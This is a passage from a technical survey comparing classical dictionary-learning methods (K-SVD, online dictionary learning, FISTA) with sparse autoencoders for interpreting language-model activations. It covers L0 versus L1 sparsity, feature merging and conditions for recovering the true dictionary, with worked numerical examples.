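½Σ‖y − Dx‖² = ½Σ‖y‖² − tr(DᵀB) + ½tr(DᵀDA),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term on the right doesn't depend on D. The other two depend on the data only through A and B, so these two matrices are enough to find the dictionary that best fits all the past activations with their stored codes. The algorithm can discard the activations themselves.

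A_jj is the sum of atom j's squared coefficients. A_ij is the sum of the products of atom i's and atom j's coefficients, so it measures how strongly the two have been active together. Column j of B is the sum of all activations, each multiplied by its coefficient for atom j.

The codes in these sums go out of date because the algorithm computed the early ones with a poor dictionary and can't recompute them without the activations. Mairal and colleagues therefore give older batches less weight. After t batches, batch i has weight (i/t)^ρ. For a million image patches, ρ = 15 worked best of the values they tried, though 10 and 20 were almost as good. The weighting didn't help for 100,000 patches or fewer.

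This weighting makes the algorithm rely mostly on recent batches. With ρ = 15, a batch from halfway through the run has 1/32,768 of the weight of the latest one, and the total weight is about a sixteenth of what it would be without forgetting. For the Gemma data with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, forgetting would reduce an average atom's 12,800 uses to the equivalent of 800, compared with 320 in a single DB-KSVD batch. Atoms for rare features should still be steadier than in DB-KSVD, but the difference should be smaller than it would be without forgetting.

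### Updating an atom

To update atom j, the algorithm computes

u_j = d_j + (b_j − Da_j)/A_jj,

where a_j and b_j are the jth columns of A and B. If u_j is longer than one, the algorithm shortens it to length one, and otherwise it leaves it alone. The result is the new d_j. The difference b_j − Da_j is the sum of the residuals of past activations, each multiplied by its coefficient for atom j. If the activations that use the atom are consistently missing something, the update adds it to the atom.

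The example used earlier for K-SVD shows the difference between the two methods. Atom j is (1, 0), two activations use it with coefficients 2 and 1, and the other atoms leave (2, 1) and (1, 2) for it to explain. The residuals are (0, 1) and (0, 2), so their weighted sum is (0, 4). A_jj is 2² + 1² = 5, which gives

u_j = (1, 0) + (0, 4)/5 = (1, 0.8).

Shortening the atom to length one gives (0.78, 0.62), and the squared error falls from 5 to 2.19. K-SVD reached an error of 1 because it also refitted the coefficients. Online dictionary learning leaves the old coefficients in A and B, and the new atom affects only the codes of activations in later batches.

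For fixed A and B, updating the dictionary is a convex problem, and cycling through the atoms until they stop changing would reach its best solution. Mairal and colleagues found that one cycle per batch was enough in practice, because the previous dictionary is already a good starting point. They also replace atoms that are never or hardly ever used with randomly chosen training examples. For an atom that no activation has used, A_jj is zero and the formula above would divide by zero.

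### What the convergence proof covers

The proof compares the true objective, which uses the best code for each activation under the current dictionary, with the objective that the algorithm minimises, which uses the stored codes. A stored code is never better than the best code, so the second objective is never below the average of the first over the same activations. The changes to the dictionary shrink at least as fast as 1/t, and the gap between the two objectives shrinks to zero. Because both objectives are smooth and one is never below the other, they have the same slope where they meet in the limit. A dictionary that the algorithm can no longer improve is therefore also a stationary point of the true objective, where no small change gives a first-order improvement.

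A stationary point may not be the best dictionary, and the theorem doesn't imply that its atoms match the features that generated the data. Mairal and colleagues note that no algorithm for this problem is guaranteed to find the global optimum. In their experiments on image patches, different starting points led to nearly the same objective value, but dictionaries with the same objective value can contain different atoms.

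The theorem also needs three assumptions:

- The activations are bounded.
- A, divided by the number of batches, stays safely away from being singular. An atom that is never used violates this.
- The lasso has a unique solution for every activation, with some margin. Atoms that are nearly parallel and active together can violate this.

Adding small squared penalties to the objective would enforce the last two assumptions. The proof covers only the basic algorithm, without forgetting or the other improvements that made it fast, though Mairal and colleagues expect it to extend to these. There is also no convergence result for a version with an L0 limit.

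### Memory and time with 16,384 atoms

A has one entry for every pair of atoms. With 16,384 atoms, that is 268 million entries, or about 1.1 GB at four bytes each. B and D each take another 0.15 GB for Gemma-2-2B. These amounts stay the same however much data is used, whereas storing 2.6 million activations takes 24 GB. However, A grows with the square of the number of atoms. A full A would take 4 terabytes for the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 1 million atoms, and over 4,600 terabytes for the largest, which has 34 million.

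Each batch also requires a large amount of computation that doesn't depend on its size. A cycle of atom updates takes roughly dm² multiplications, about 0.6 trillion here, and computing the table of inner products DᵀD for LARS takes as many again. Coding a batch of 512 activations with 20 nonzeros each adds only about 0.02 trillion. A batch size of 512 worked best in Mairal and colleagues' experiments, but their dictionaries had at most 1,024 atoms and their patches at most 432 dimensions, so the fixed part was far smaller. For 2.6 million Gemma activations, using batches of 65,536 would reduce the total work by a factor of about 40, but the dictionary would be updated only 40 times instead of about 5,000.

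Online dictionary learning was already fast on image data in 2009. It learned 256 atoms from about 7 million colour patches in about 8 minutes, using eight processor cores and two passes over the data.

### How it differs from K-SVD and from training an SAE

| | K-SVD | Online dictionary learning | Basic SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | at most k nonzeros | L1 penalty | L1 penalty |
| Finding a code | greedy search | lasso solver | one encoder pass |
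| Atom update | atom and its coefficients together | atom only, using A and B | gradient step on atoms and encoder |
| Data behind each update | all of it (current batch in DB-KSVD) | current batch and running sums | current batch |
| Learning rate to tune | no | no | yes |

The table does not show whether the running sums lead to a better dictionary than gradient descent would. Mairal and colleagues tested this on image patches by keeping the lasso codes and replacing only the atom update with a gradient step. With a carefully tuned learning rate, gradient descent did about as well as their method. The main benefit of the running sums was therefore that there is no learning rate to choose, because dividing by A_jj gives each atom its own step size.

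This experiment also suggests that, if the atom update matters little once it is well tuned, differences between online dictionary learning and SAEs probably depend more on how each method finds its codes. Mairal and colleagues' algorithm can require coefficients to be nonnegative. With that constraint, the first FISTA step from zero has the same form as the basic SAE encoder: a matrix product, an offset and a ReLU. In the toy example, that step activated all three atoms, and only the later steps removed a1.

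### Sparse coding of BERT's hidden states

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied a related method to BERT, a Google language model, using the 12-layer version with 768-dimensional activations. They expected features from early layers to persist in the residual stream, so they trained a single dictionary on activations from all layers. They call its atoms transformer factors.

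Yun and colleagues required nonnegative coefficients and found the codes with FISTA, using 1,000 steps although about 300 were usually enough. They tried penalties λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. After coding each batch of 200 activations, they took one step on the atoms, scaled by the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, and kept each atom's length at one or less. They gave frequent words such as "the" less weight so that these words would not dominate the dictionary. Training took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one graphics card. They don't give the number of atoms, saying only that it is typically larger than the dimension of the activations.

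Yun and colleagues use the same objective as online dictionary learning, except that they add word weights and ban negative coefficients. As in online dictionary learning, they use small batches, solve the full lasso problem for each activation and limit the length of atoms. Their diagonal of second derivatives corresponds to A_jj in Mairal and colleagues' formula. But they describe no running sums, and they take a single approximate step where the 2009 algorithm solves for each atom in turn. They therefore test L1 dictionary learning on activations, but not the part of the 2009 algorithm that distinguishes it from similar methods.

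To find out where in the network a factor belongs, they plotted the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer. The curves were smooth and peaked in either the early or the later layers. The same plot for single neurons showed no clear pattern.

**Low-level factors** peak in early layers and mostly represent one sense of a word. One responds to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". Its strongest examples in the input layer include every sense of the word, but by layer 4 they include only the verb. Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech. A classifier using only this factor's coefficient at layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The factor clearly separates the two uses, but the comparison somewhat favours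 it because the classifier handled only one word, which was already known to suit the factor.

**Mid-level factors** peak after layer 6 and respond to patterns within a sentence. One detects measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres. None of its 200 strongest examples fit this description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

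Yun and colleagues interpret another factor as a detector of consecutive adjectives, and they tested this by editing one of its strongest examples, a line from an album review:

| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original, with a list of enthusiastic adjectives | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
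| Unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

The results only partly support the factor's label. A full list of neutral adjectives gives a lower coefficient than a text with most of its adjectives removed. The factor may respond to the language of reviews at least as much as to the grammatical pattern.

**High-level factors** depend on longer stretches of text. One responds to repeated passages, regardless of the words, and another to the opening of a biography. Their curves look like those of mid-level factors, so Yun and colleagues had to separate the two groups by hand. To help, they masked random words in each example and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each word contributes to the coefficient. For the biography factor, the name, date of birth, family relations and career all contributed.

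Most of these labels are based on a factor's strongest examples, so they are weak evidence of what the factor means when its coefficient is small. Still, two years before SAEs became the usual tool, the study showed that lasso codes of a transformer's activations can yield factors that people can interpret.

### DL-FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare SAEs with a classical method they call DL-FISTA. It minimises the same objective as Mairal and colleagues' 2009 algorithm, with the same limit on atom length, and alternates between coding the activations with FISTA and updating the atoms. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite the 2009 algorithm as an example of this alternation, but they don't describe running sums or specify the rule for updating the atoms. DL-FISTA did better than SAEs on their small synthetic problems, but this is evidence about solving the lasso for each activation, not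 about online dictionary learning as a whole.

For Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA learned 2,048 atoms from 50,000 tokens, compared with the 2.6 million activations used for DB-KSVD. Training used 100 FISTA steps per code and updated the dictionary every 50 training steps. For Gemma-2-2B, it learned 16,384 atoms with λ = 0.1. Evaluation used 200 FISTA steps per code on both models. On synthetic data, DL-FISTA took about as long as an SAE for up to 1,000 features, but its running time rose to as much as 6,000 seconds for larger problems.

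*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) uses the term "sparse coding" more loosely, for a method that finds codes by ordinary gradient steps on the L1-penalised error. Without soft thresholding, such steps rarely make a coefficient exactly zero, so the L0 of the codes depends on how small a coefficient must be to count as zero.

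## What changes when sparsity is a count (L0) or a penalty (L1)?

K-SVD limits the number of nonzero coefficients in a code, while online dictionary learning penalizes the sum of their absolute values. Both rules produce sparse codes, but the active coefficients have different values, and when atoms overlap, the selected atoms can differ too. SAE variants use both rules, as well as several compromises between them.

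### Hard and soft thresholding

The two rules are easiest to compare when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Write c = Dᵀy for the inner products of an activation with the atoms. The squared error is then

‖y − Dx‖² = Σ(cᵢ − xᵢ)² + a constant,

where the constant comes from the part of y that lies outside the span of the atoms. Each coefficient has its own term in the sum, so we can choose the coefficients one at a time.

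Setting a coefficient to zero adds cᵢ² to the squared error, and setting it to the inner product cᵢ adds nothing. With a limit of k nonzeros, the best code therefore keeps the k inner products with the largest absolute values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which is called hard thresholding. A fixed penalty θ for each nonzero has a similar effect. If the squared error is multiplied by ½, the best code keeps cᵢ whenever ½cᵢ² is greater than θ.

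With an L1 penalty, each coefficient has to minimise

½(cᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ|xᵢ|.

For positive xᵢ the slope of this function is xᵢ − cᵢ + λ, which is zero at xᵢ = cᵢ − λ. Negative coefficients work the same way with the signs reversed. If cᵢ lies between −λ and λ, zero is the best value. The L1 penalty therefore removes small inner products and moves all the others towards zero by λ. FISTA applies this soft thresholding at every step.

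Take an activation whose inner products with four orthonormal atoms are 3, −2, 1 and 0.4:

| Rule | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At most two nonzeros | (3, −2, 0, 0) | 1.16 |
| L1 penalty with λ = 1 | (2, −1, 0, 0) | 3.16 |

Both rules select the same atoms, but the L1 penalty also shrinks each active coefficient towards zero by λ, which adds λ² to the error for each one. This shrinkage is proportionally larger for weaker coefficients, so the 3 loses a third of its value and the −2 loses half. Lowering λ would reduce the bias, but any value below 1 would also activate the third atom, because λ sets both the cut-off and the amount of shrinkage. A hard threshold avoids this conflict.

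Values of λ from different papers are not directly comparable. Many SAE losses omit the factor of ½ on the squared error, which halves the shrinkage for a given λ.

### What changes when atoms overlap

When atoms overlap, the best value of one coefficient depends on the others. Under a count, guaranteeing the best code generally requires comparing sets of atoms, and the problem becomes NP-hard. The L1 problem stays manageable because it is convex for a fixed dictionary, meaning that halfway between any two codes, the objective is never higher than the average of its values at those codes. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a solver that reaches a local minimum has found a best code.

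The count of nonzeros is not convex. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have one nonzero each, but the code halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has two. All three have an L1 norm of 1. The count also has no useful gradient for training, because it stays constant until a coefficient reaches zero. For these reasons, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the L1 penalty as a tractable substitute for the count.

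The three-atom example shows that the two measures can also disagree about which code is best. The atoms are a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (0, 1) and a3 = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (1.2, 2.6) has the true code (0, 1, 2). Its three sparsest exact codes tie on L0 but differ on L1:

| Atoms used | Code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 and a3 | (0, 1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| a1 and a2 | (1.2, 2.6, 0) | 2 | 3.8 |
| a1 and a3 | (−0.75, 0, 3.25) | 2 | 4 |

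The true code has the smallest L1 norm of all exact codes, including those with three nonzeros. Every exact code has the form (1.2 − 0.6t, 2.6 − 0.8t, t), and its L1 norm falls until t = 2, which gives the true code, and then rises.

However, the code using a2 and a3 would have the lower L1 norm even if the network had built this activation from a1 and a2, because a2 and a3 both point roughly towards the activation and can reconstruct it with small coefficients. L0 and L1 provably give the same code only under conditions that restrict how much the atoms overlap.

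The lasso, with a factor of ½ on the squared error and λ = 0.18, returns 0.9 and 1.9 instead of 1 and 2. When two atoms with inner product g both have positive coefficients, each coefficient shrinks by λ/(1 + g). Here g = 0.8, so each shrinks by 0.18/1.8 = 0.1. If g were −0.8, each would shrink by 0.9. Since the bias depends on which atoms are active together, multiplying every coefficient by the same factor can't remove it. Refitting the selected atoms' coefficients by least squares, without the penalty, does remove it and gives exactly 1 and 2.

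### Fixed and variable budgets

A fixed k gives every activation the same number of atoms, however simple or complex it is. Suppose that two activations have these inner products with four orthonormal atoms:

| Activation | Inner products | Active atoms with k = 2 | Active atoms with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Complex | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

With k = 2, the code for the simple activation includes the 0.2, which may be noise, and the code for the complex one omits the 1.6 and the 1.5. The L1 penalty lets the number of nonzero coefficients differ between the two, but it also shrinks all the coefficients by 0.5.

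An L1 penalty doesn't cap the number of active atoms for any single activation. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) raised a related objection to some earlier autoencoders, whose penalties controlled how often each unit was active across the whole data set. Such a penalty can be satisfied even if some inputs have dense codes. Makhzani and Frey instead kept the k largest encoder outputs for each input and set the others to zero.

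Matching pursuit can vary the number of atoms per activation without an L1 penalty. It can stop once the remaining error is small enough, so complex activations get more atoms. Arora and colleagues found that varying the limit didn't help on word embeddings, but activations may vary more in complexity.

### Negative coefficients

The classical algorithms allow negative coefficients, and most SAEs don't. This difference is separate from the choice between L0 and L1, but it can still change which atoms a method selects.

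In the three-atom example, ordinary matching pursuit picks a3 and then a1, with a negative coefficient on a1. If coefficients can't be negative, it picks a2 instead of a1, which gives the true pair. A least-squares refit then gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 2.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same effect with an L1 penalty. Three features point in directions 120° apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged. The exact code with the smallest L1 norm is (0.2, 0, −0.2) if coefficients can be negative, and (0.4, 0.2, 0) if they can't. Only the non-negative code identifies the two strongest features. Neither code recovers the original strengths, because the activation doesn't determine them.

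Non-negative codes make sense if a feature is either absent or present to some degree. But when two features point in opposite directions, a non-negative code needs two atoms, while a signed code can represent both with one, using positive coefficients for one feature and negative for the other. If both features are active, they partly cancel, and no method can recover what is lost. In another of Cui and colleagues' examples, opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 leave 0.2 in the activation, so the sparsest code gives 0.2 for the stronger feature and zero for the other.

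About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients on the vision model DINOv2 were negative. When Valentin and colleagues ran matching pursuit with an SAE's dictionary instead, only about 5% were negative. The coding step was the same, so the difference comes from the atoms. Training with non-negative codes evidently orients SAE atoms so that matching pursuit rarely assigns them negative coefficients.

The 50% figure doesn't show that DB-KSVD atoms represent opposite pairs. The signs of K-SVD atoms are arbitrary, so flipping half of the atoms might make nearly all the coefficients positive. If individual atoms instead have many coefficients of both signs, flipping would still leave many negative, and a reader has to interpret each atom's positive and negative directions separately. The share of negative coefficients for each atom would distinguish these cases.

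### How SAEs impose sparsity

**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** For orthonormal atoms, the basic SAE encoder can perform non-negative soft thresholding exactly. If the rows of W are the atoms and every entry of b is −λ, ReLU(Wy + b) subtracts λ from each inner product and sets negative results to zero. Training can increase the encoder's weights to compensate for the subtraction, but the L1 penalty still pushes the coefficients down.

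**Gated SAEs**, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one set of encoder outputs, the gate, to choose which atoms are active and another set to determine their coefficients. Karvonen and colleagues describe the L1 penalty as applying only to the gate. The gate's on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the loss also includes the error of a second reconstruction, made from the gate's outputs before the switch. A Gated SAE takes about 50% more computation per pass than a basic one.

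**TopK SAEs**, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2024, keep the k largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero, a rule from Makhzani and Frey. They have no sparsity penalty, so they avoid the shrinkage that a penalty causes. Versions that also apply a ReLU can have fewer than k active atoms, because some of the k largest outputs may be negative.

**BatchTopK SAEs** apply the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of b activations, they keep the b × k largest outputs, so complex activations can use more atoms than simple ones. For the two activations in the table above, with k = 2, BatchTopK would keep 5, 2, 1.8 and 1.6, giving one atom to the simple activation and three to the complex one. During training, an activation's code therefore depends on the rest of its batch. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this rule.

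**JumpReLU SAEs** leave an encoder output unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise set it to zero. This is non-negative hard thresholding, with a separate learned threshold for each atom. The output jumps at the threshold, so training needs an artificial gradient there. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a version whose penalty sums the tanh of each coefficient. This penalty behaves like L1 for small coefficients but levels off for large ones, so it shrinks them very little.

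**p-annealing** keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the penalty during training. Karvonen and colleagues replace the L1 norm with

λΣxᵢᵖ,

starting at p = 1 and lowering p to 0.2. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of nonzeros. The pull on a coefficient is λpxᵢᵖ⁻¹, which at p = 0.2 is about 120 times as strong for a coefficient of 0.01 as for one of 4. With L1 it would be the same for both. Small coefficients therefore go to zero while large ones barely shrink. The penalty is not convex for p below 1, so training starts with L1 to reach a good region first. It also adjusts λ as p changes, to keep the overall strength of the penalty steady.

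| Design | Active atoms | Shrinkage from a penalty | Atoms per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | positive outputs | yes | varies |
| Gated | positive gate outputs | mostly avoided | varies |
| TopK | k largest outputs | none | at most k |
| BatchTopK | largest outputs in the batch | none | varies, about k on average |
| JumpReLU | outputs above a threshold | small for large coefficients | varies |
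| p-annealing | positive outputs | small for large coefficients | varies |

Karvonen and colleagues tested p-annealing on language models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where properties such as "there is a knight on f3" serve as known features. For each property, they took the F1 score of the atom that best detects it, then averaged these scores across properties. SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently scored higher than those trained with a constant L1 penalty and about as high as Gated SAEs. P-annealing and Gated SAEs also both greatly reduced shrinkage.

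Penalties and counts can both leave some atoms permanently inactive. Turning an atom off always lowers an L1 penalty, and under TopK an atom whose activation is never among the k largest receives no gradient. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that about 20% of atoms were inactive in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 atoms. In a test of p-annealing on Pythia-160M with a dictionary of this size, about 27% were inactive. Makhzani and Frey started with a large k, such as 100, so that every unit would receive some training, and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training.

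### L1 and TopK compared

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compares L1 and TopK SAEs on a small synthetic model that compresses 32 features, each active with probability 0.05, into eight dimensions. The model represents 22 features well and drops the others. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the model's activations, using three random seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

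| SAE | Average L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK reconstructs the activations better than the L1 SAE at similar L0, and its error is several times lower once L0 reaches about 9. It also recovers more features at an L0 of about 4, but this lead is gone by about 9. Part of the gap at 4 could be due to the L1 SAE having 0.4 more active atoms on average, since TopK's own recovery rate falls from 100% to 53% between k = 4 and k = 6.

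The number of active atoms has a larger effect than the choice between L1 and TopK. On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 well-represented features are active at a time, so every SAE in the table activates more atoms than necessary. For both designs, using more atoms lowers the error but worsens recovery, and the SAE with the lowest error recovers the fewest features.

To measure shrinkage directly, Bal took 5,000 new activations, kept the atoms that each SAE had selected, and refitted only the coefficients to minimise the error. For the L1 SAE with λ = 0.1, refitting removed 91.2% of the error and raised the active coefficients by 22.5% on average. For TopK with k = 4, it removed 64.8% of the error but lowered the average coefficient by only 0.05%.

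The 22.5% rise in the L1 coefficients is good evidence of shrinkage, because TopK coefficients show no such shift. The 91.2% reduction in error is weaker evidence, because refitting also removed most of the TopK error, and TopK has no L1 penalty. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting an imprecise encoder. If the errors on the new activations were close to those in the table, refitting would leave the L1 SAE with an error of about 0.0013 and the TopK SAE with about 0.0037. The L1 SAE may therefore have selected atoms at least as suitable for reconstruction as the TopK SAE did, and most of its disadvantage may come from their coefficients.

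A one-pass encoder can produce coefficients that are too small even without a penalty. Cui and colleagues give an example with three feature directions 120° apart. An encoder that uses the correct directions and no offsets gives (0.3, 0, 0), while the best non-negative code is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The coefficients shrink because the directions overlap negatively, so replacing L1 with TopK would not fix the problem.

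Bal's results come from a single-author study of one very small model. Cosine similarity measures only whether an atom points in the right direction. Bal ran separate causal tests of whether such atoms affect the model's output.

### Why sparsity favours merged features

Both L0 and L1 can favour a dictionary that combines features. Suppose that two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, have length one and always occur together with strength 1. The activation is f1 + f2, and either of these dictionaries reconstructs it perfectly:

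| Dictionary | Coefficients | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate atoms f1 and f2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One merged atom, (f1 + f2)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged atom is better on both measures. Merging is arguably not a mistake, since nothing in the activations shows that there are two features. If their strengths varied independently, a single atom would no longer fit every activation, and separate atoms would give a lower reconstruction error.

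Merging can also lower the average L0 or L1 when the features sometimes occur apart. Suppose a dictionary has only two atoms, f1 and the merged atom m. To represent f2 alone, it needs 1.41m − f1, which has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.41. Compared with the correct dictionary, it uses one more nonzero whenever f2 occurs alone and one fewer whenever the features occur together. Its average L0 is therefore lower if the features occur together more often than f2 occurs alone, but its average L1 is lower only if they occur together more than about 2.4 times as often as f2 occurs alone. An SAE with non-negative codes can't represent f2 this way, because it can't subtract f1.

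If the dictionary has room for a third atom, adding m alongside f1 and f2 lowers both averages if the features ever occur together, even if they usually occur apart. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't remove the incentive to learn combinations.

Unlike an average penalty, a fixed limit doesn't penalise nonzeros up to the limit and allows none beyond it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, with a limit of one active atom. Suppose that f1 alone, f2 alone and both together each occur with probability 0.3, always with strength 1. The correct dictionary has an error of 1 whenever both occur, for an average of 0.30. Tilting the first atom from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.53) creates an error of 0.28 when f1 occurs alone but reduces the error when both occur to 0.11, so the average falls to about 0.115.

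Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider an SAE that selects the atom with the largest inner product and uses that inner product as the coefficient. Matching pursuit does the same when it selects only one atom, so the calculation also applies to K-SVD with k = 1. They prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum in this case, so gradient descent moves away from it.

Makhzani and Frey's results on images of handwritten digits fit this pattern. Their autoencoder learned small, local pieces of strokes with k = 100 and longer strokes with k = 40. The longer strokes combine pieces that tend to occur together.

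### When L0 is set too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested the effect in trained SAEs. Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved away from the correct dictionary even when it started there, and the atoms for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first. When the correlation was negative, this component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the atoms did not mix features.

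In a larger experiment with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE with the correct L0 again learned the right features. An L0 of 5 affected every atom, while an L0 of 18 still left many atoms correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many atoms wrong. Starting with too many active atoms therefore seems safer than starting with too few, which also supports Makhzani and Frey's schedule.

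Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. If we compare two methods at the same low L0, the one with the worse dictionary can have the lower error. This applies whether we are comparing K-SVD with SAEs or one SAE design with another.

The true features of real models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging L0 by a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Mixing the same features into many atoms makes them more alike, and in the synthetic experiments this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few atoms to detect labelled concepts also worked best near that point. On one Gemma layer the proxy barely changed over a wide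 range of L0, so it is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding an exact optimum.

A single L0 may also suit some atoms and not others. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some atoms seemed to have become cleaner while others seemed to mix more features. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because each atom has its own threshold. In the synthetic experiment, JumpReLU SAEs also reached an L0 close to the true value of 11 at many penalty strengths.

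The DB-KSVD dictionaries for the same Gemma layer used k = 80 at most, well below the L0 of 200 estimated for SAEs. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the estimate came mainly from SAEs with 32,768 atoms, at least twice as many as the DB-KSVD dictionaries had. Smaller dictionaries represent fewer features and should need a lower L0. Still, the argument for mixing does not depend on using an SAE, so these DB-KSVD dictionaries may contain mixed features for the same reason.

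## When can the true dictionary be recovered at all?

Merged atoms can beat the true features on both reconstruction and sparsity, so a better optimiser would not always get closer to the true features. Suppose that a network builds its activations as y = Dx with sparse codes x. To recover the true features, we need each activation to have only one sparse code once we know D, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues call code-level identifiability. We also need the activations to determine D, which they call dictionary identifiability. If either condition fails, we can't rely on K-SVD, online dictionary learning or an SAE to find the true features.

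### Is the code unique once the dictionary is known?

Suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzeros, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzeros, and the dictionary D maps it to zero, so some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set is called the spark of D. Codes with at most k nonzeros are unique if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

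In the three-atom example, any two atoms are linearly independent, but a3 = 0.6·a1 + 0.8·a2, so the spark is 3. This guarantees a unique code only for k = 1, which is why the activation (1.2, 2.6) could have three different codes with two nonzeros.

The spark can't exceed d + 1, and a dictionary of random atoms reaches this maximum with probability one. For Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304, codes with up to 1,152 nonzeros would then be unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is usually infeasible. Uniqueness also doesn't provide a way to find the code or guarantee that a little noise won't change it.

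The coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, is easy to compute and gives a guarantee for practical algorithms. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2007 theorem by Tropp and Gilbert that orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation both find the true code if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

L1 minimisation here means choosing the exact code with the smallest L1 norm. To derive the condition for matching pursuit, suppose k atoms generate the activation, and let c be the largest absolute value among their coefficients.

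- The atom with this coefficient has an absolute inner product of at least c − (k − 1)μc with the activation, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μc.
- Any atom outside the true set has an absolute inner product of at most kμc.

The search picks a correct atom if the lower limit is above the upper one, which happens when (2k − 1)μ < 1, a rearrangement of the condition above. Removing correct atoms leaves a residual that is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument also covers every later pick. It also applies to the plain matching pursuit in DB-KSVD, although that version may need to pick the same atom more than once to get the coefficients right.

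No overcomplete dictionary can have an arbitrarily small coherence. The Welch bound states that

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))).

Substituting this minimum into the condition on k gives the best guarantee that any dictionary of a given size could have:

| Model | Dimensions | Atoms | Lowest possible μ | Largest guaranteed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 4,096 | 0.0138 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.0193 | 26 |
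| Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 0.0325 | 15 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | 0.0352 | 14 |

Valentin and colleagues test k = 20, 40 and 80. On Gemma-2-2B, the guarantee could cover only k = 20, and on Pythia-160M it covers none of the three. Covering k = 20 requires μ below 1/39, so every pair of atoms must be within 1.5° of perpendicular. DB-KSVD dictionaries contain some nearly parallel atoms, so μ is close to 1 and the guarantee covers only k = 1. For very large dictionaries, the lowest possible μ approaches 1/√d, so doubling the largest k that can be guaranteed takes about four times as many dimensions.

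The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst choice of atoms and coefficients, so recovery can still succeed at a larger k. In the three-atom example, μ is 0.8 and the guarantee stops at k = 1, yet the lasso found both atoms of the true code. Matching pursuit failed on the same activation. Outside the guarantee, the result depends on the activation and the solver. The coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, so one near-duplicate among 16,384 atoms ruins the guarantee even if the other atoms overlap very little.

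The restricted isometry property takes whole sets of atoms into account. A dictionary has this property of order s, with constant δ, if

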